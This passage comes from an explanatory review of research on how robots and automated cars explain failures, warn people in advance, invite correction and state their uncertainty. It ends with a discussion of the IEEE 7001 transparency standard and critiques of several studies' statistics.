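| Failed action and cause | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view |
| Last success and failed action | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object |
| Last success, failed action and cause | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view |

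The analysis covered 70 people. Each first tried to identify the cause and remedy for six failures without any explanation, then did the same for 12 more with their group's explanation. Das and colleagues measured how much the cause and remedy scores improved, so both outcomes reflect people's performance rather than their ratings.

People were better at identifying the cause of a robot's mistake when the explanation included it than when it didn't (p = 0.014), which is unsurprising because the explanation gave them the answer. Choosing a remedy was a harder test, because no explanation named one. People who were told the cause improved significantly more on this test than people given no explanation (p = 0.007), but the researchers report no significant advantage over people whose explanations left out the cause.

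They also recommend mentioning the last successful action. The evidence for this is weaker, because they compared people who were told the last successful action with people who received no explanation, and about half of the first group also learned the cause.

The fullest explanation was most useful for faults inside the robot, such as a software error, which people could not see in the pictures. For these faults, people chose significantly better remedies with it than with no explanation (p = 0.044). None of the explanations made a significant difference to the remedies people chose for visible problems.

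Das and colleagues then trained a neural network on kitchen scenes to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's internal data. In tests on office scenes, its sentences matched the correct ones 82 per cent of the time on average. In a second study with 41 people, the network's explanations helped participants find causes (p < 0.001), but the improvement in choosing remedies was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

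The researchers conclude that these explanations work as well as hand-written ones, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that. They also chose the one of ten trained networks that performed best on the same 12 office scenes that participants saw, so the network would probably make more mistakes in a new building. A wrong explanation could be worse than none if it leads someone to move a box when the problem is that the arm cannot reach.

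### Warnings before a failure

A robot that foresees a problem can warn people before it fails. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared such warnings with explanations given after a failure. They showed 186 people three videos of a real robot adding a screw to a kit of gearbox parts. In one, the screw bin was empty; in another, someone moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws; and in the third, the kit's tray was out of reach.

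Each person heard three kinds of message, one per video. In the first, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In the second, also given after the failure, it named the failed step, for instance that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. The third was a warning. The robot's software kept checking the assumptions behind its next steps, and when an assumption no longer held, the robot said what was wrong and what it would therefore be unable to do.

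After each video, people chose the cause of the failure from a list. This was the study's only test of performance.

| Problem | Correct with no reason | Correct with failed step named afterwards | Correct with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% |
| Screw bin moved | 59.4% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Tray out of reach | 33.3% | 38.7% | 81.3% |

The warnings also got the best ratings for trust, intelligence, helpfulness and timing, and 127 people preferred them. But only the warnings gave the underlying reason, so their advantage may have come from their content rather than their timing.

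Naming the failed step could mislead people. When the bin was empty, 52 per cent of those who heard that the robot could not detect a screw concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to see. Only 5 per cent of people who heard no reason made that mistake. The message was true, but someone who acted on it would have checked the camera instead of refilling the bin.

The timing ratings do not distinguish between the two explanations either. The robot gave both of its after-failure messages at the same point, yet people rated the timing of the more detailed one as more appropriate (4.35 out of 7, compared with 3.76), so they were apparently judging the content as well. A better-controlled experiment would give one group the reason before the failure and another group the same reason after it. It would also let people act, because the main benefit of an early warning is the time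 to refill the bin, which people watching a video cannot do.

### Telling a driver what the car is doing

Drivers have much less time to work out what is happening. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard no message.

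The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed only in how often drivers ran over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over it 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Drivers who heard only the reason did no better than those who heard nothing, although the researchers write in the abstract that the reason alone improved driving. The reported F value for this measure corresponds to a p of about 0.011, which would be about 0.065 after correction for the six measures.

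Drivers accepted the car more when it gave a reason. The full message produced the most negative feelings, even though it went with the safest driving. The result about feelings needs confirmation, because Koo and colleagues say that higher scores are more positive but then treat the highest average as the least positive. They suggest that two pieces of information are too much to take in during an emergency, and that "Car is braking" alone encourages drivers to leave everything to the car.

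In later work at the University of Michigan, Lionel Robert and his colleagues found that an autonomous car's explanations increased trust only if the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. This fits the preference for warnings in LeMasurier and colleagues' study, but it again concerns what people felt.

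Neither driving study shows whether explanations help people catch a car's mistakes. In Koo and colleagues' simulator, the car braked for real hazards, and the steering data measured how well drivers did their own part of the driving. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, a study would need a car that sometimes brakes for no reason or fails to brake for a pedestrian.

### Do people step in at the right moment?

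In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with a robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm try to place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push it towards the right hole at any time. The arm was programmed to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts for half of them and 25 per cent for the others. It moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal. Participants believed it was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed script.

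People made more unnecessary corrections to the good robot, interrupting 9.8 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 per cent for the poor robot (p = 0.017). When the motion was legible or predictable, they also stepped in earlier with the good robot. With legible motion, the good robot had 16 per cent of its path left when people pushed it, while the poor robot had 4 per cent left. The researchers suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. They had expected people to trust the good robot and leave it alone for longer.

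The results on missed corrections are harder to interpret. According to the paper, people failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's failures and 2.8 per cent of the good robot's. It also reports that, of the attempts people left alone, 4.1 per cent of the poor robot's and 7.1 per cent of the good robot's were going to fail.

These figures do not fit together. The poor robot was going to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts, so a person who missed 11.3 per cent of those would have let about five failures through. Since they could have correctly left alone at most 16 other attempts, failures would make up about a quarter of the attempts they left alone, not 4.1 per cent. The figures fit almost exactly if the labels on the two pairs have been swapped. People would then have missed 4.1 per cent of the poor robot's failures and 7.1 per cent of the good robot's. That would reverse one of the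 paper's main findings and support the researchers' original prediction that people would miss more of a good robot's failures.

Whichever labels are right, legible motion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. It may still help, since a study with only ten people in each combination of ability and motion could miss an effect. However, people who can read a robot's goal sooner do not necessarily make better decisions about when to intervene. Participants in this task could also wait until the arm was almost at a hole, when its goal was obvious however it had moved.

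### Naming what the robot is unsure about

Pushing a robot's arm to the right hole fixes only that attempt. To prevent the next mistake, the robot has to work out which part of its behaviour the person was correcting and change its reward function to match. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) describes a robot that helps by naming the feature it is unsure about. The person gives demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm.

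Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from a laptop vary. The robot cannot tell from this whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was simply too busy to attend to it. Merker and colleagues express the problem by adding a term for attention to the usual model of how people demonstrate:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Here the weights θ are the person's preferences, and each β is how carefully they attended to one feature. If either is zero for a feature, that feature drops out of the formula, so a person who doesn't care about it gives the same demonstrations as one who didn't attend to it.

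The method has four steps:

1. The software measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. Features that people attend to tend to vary little.
2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either attended to the feature or ignored it. Suppose the variation in distance from the laptop is nine times as likely if the person ignored the laptop, and the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand. The software is then 90 per cent sure that the person neglected it. A language model helps to rule out features that do not matter for the task, such as distance from a fork.
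3. The robot says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.
4. The software combines the old and new demonstrations. It relies on the new ones for the feature it named and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm and a mug. They knew all four objectives: the arm should hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, and steer clear of both the laptop and any people. Each person gave new demonstrations after three kinds of request: one where the robot gave no guidance, one where it first carried out the path its current reward function rated best, and one where it named the neglected feature. The researchers then measured how much the demonstrations improved the paths the robot would choose, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst path and the best.

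| Request | Average change in path quality | Workload rating | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Replay of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature produced significantly better results than the other two requests (p < 0.001), though the gain was only about 2 per cent of the range. After watching a replay, people often picked the wrong feature to emphasise. A single path can look wrong in several ways, and the flaw that looks worst may not be the one the robot's software is uncertain about. Some people still liked having a concrete path to improve, and one described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

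The researchers expected the named feature to reduce workload, but it had no significant effect (p = 0.48). People had to guide the same arm through the same task regardless of what the robot said.

Much of the improvement came from how the software used the demonstrations. When it gave every feature equal weight, the new demonstrations made the robot slightly worse (−0.017), even after the robot had named the right feature. When it applied the special weighting to all three kinds of request, they no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to, since otherwise the robot would be guessing what they had in mind. On that view, the explanation helps partly because it makes people's corrections easier for the robot to interpret.

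The robot also named the correct feature every time, because the researchers chose which feature it would name. A robot that named the wrong feature would direct people away from the real problem, and its software would then learn too little from the parts of the new demonstrations that addressed that problem.

### Asking people to choose between two paths

In October, the same researchers described a method that requires less of the teacher (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions*). The robot shows the person two paths and asks which is better. Its software keeps what it learned about the features people taught well, discards what it inferred about the ones they neglected, and picks the pair of paths whose answer should teach it the most.

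Suppose two paths are identical except that one passes closer to a person. The software considers two possibilities equally likely, that the teacher is indifferent to this distance or that the teacher would score the wider path 2 points higher. An indifferent teacher would choose the wider path half the time. One who cares would choose it with probability

1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88.

If the teacher chooses the wider path, the probability that they care rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5), or about 0.64. A question about two paths that pass equally close would leave it at 0.5.

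Another 12 people tested four versions, which combined the presence or absence of targeted questions with the presence or absence of a sentence naming the feature to focus on. In each version, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The targeted questions and the added sentence each significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest.

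Unlike in May, naming the feature also reduced people's ratings of workload (p = 0.002). Comparing two paths is mostly mental work, so having fewer things to compare probably helps more than it does when someone is moving an arm. People also found the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, but they did not clearly prefer the versions that named a feature (p = 0.23). One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the other factors.

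That participant had identified a real weakness. In simulations where people had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped quickly at first, but the robot's choices then got worse as it asked more questions. Answers based only on the distance to a person cannot show the robot how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so. As in the May study, the robot always named the right feature, and its software interpreted people's answers differently when the robot had named a feature.

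### A standard for transparency

These experiments test one explanation at a time, but a buyer or an accident investigator needs to know what a whole robot can explain. The engineering body IEEE has a standard for this, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped to write the standard, describe its draft in *IEEE P7001*. The draft covers five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system is rated separately for each group, from 0 for no transparency up to a maximum of 5. The table summarises what the draft requires of robots for two of the groups.

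| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
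| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but a designer can provide a higher level for users without the lower ones. For the public, the first level requires a robot to identify itself as a machine. Certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system, and lawyers may need its ethical risk assessment.

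IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* points out that crash recorders in driverless cars have shown what went wrong but not why. Logging the system's reasons could help answer that, but a neural network's logged reason may not be what caused its action. Even if the delivery robot that swerved at a shadow had logged its stated reason, investigators would learn more from its recorded camera images and steering.

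The draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision, so a false answer to "why did you just do that?" would not comply. But it does not specify how to build a function that answers this question, and an assessor checks whether the function is present, not whether it helps people find faults. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can make people overconfident.

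The minimum for compliance is also low. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a good manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that claiming compliance alone would be misleading, and that makers should report the level for each group. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a robot needs. In one of their examples, a hospital vacuum cleaner needs to log its decisions but not the reasons for them, because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

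That vacuum cleaner and the talking teddy bear in their other example are both fictional, and there is little public evidence that manufacturers use the standard. IEEE (2022) made it free to read, so cost is not the obstacle. Manufacturers can also use a newer document, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), which classifies the information that people may need about an AI system.
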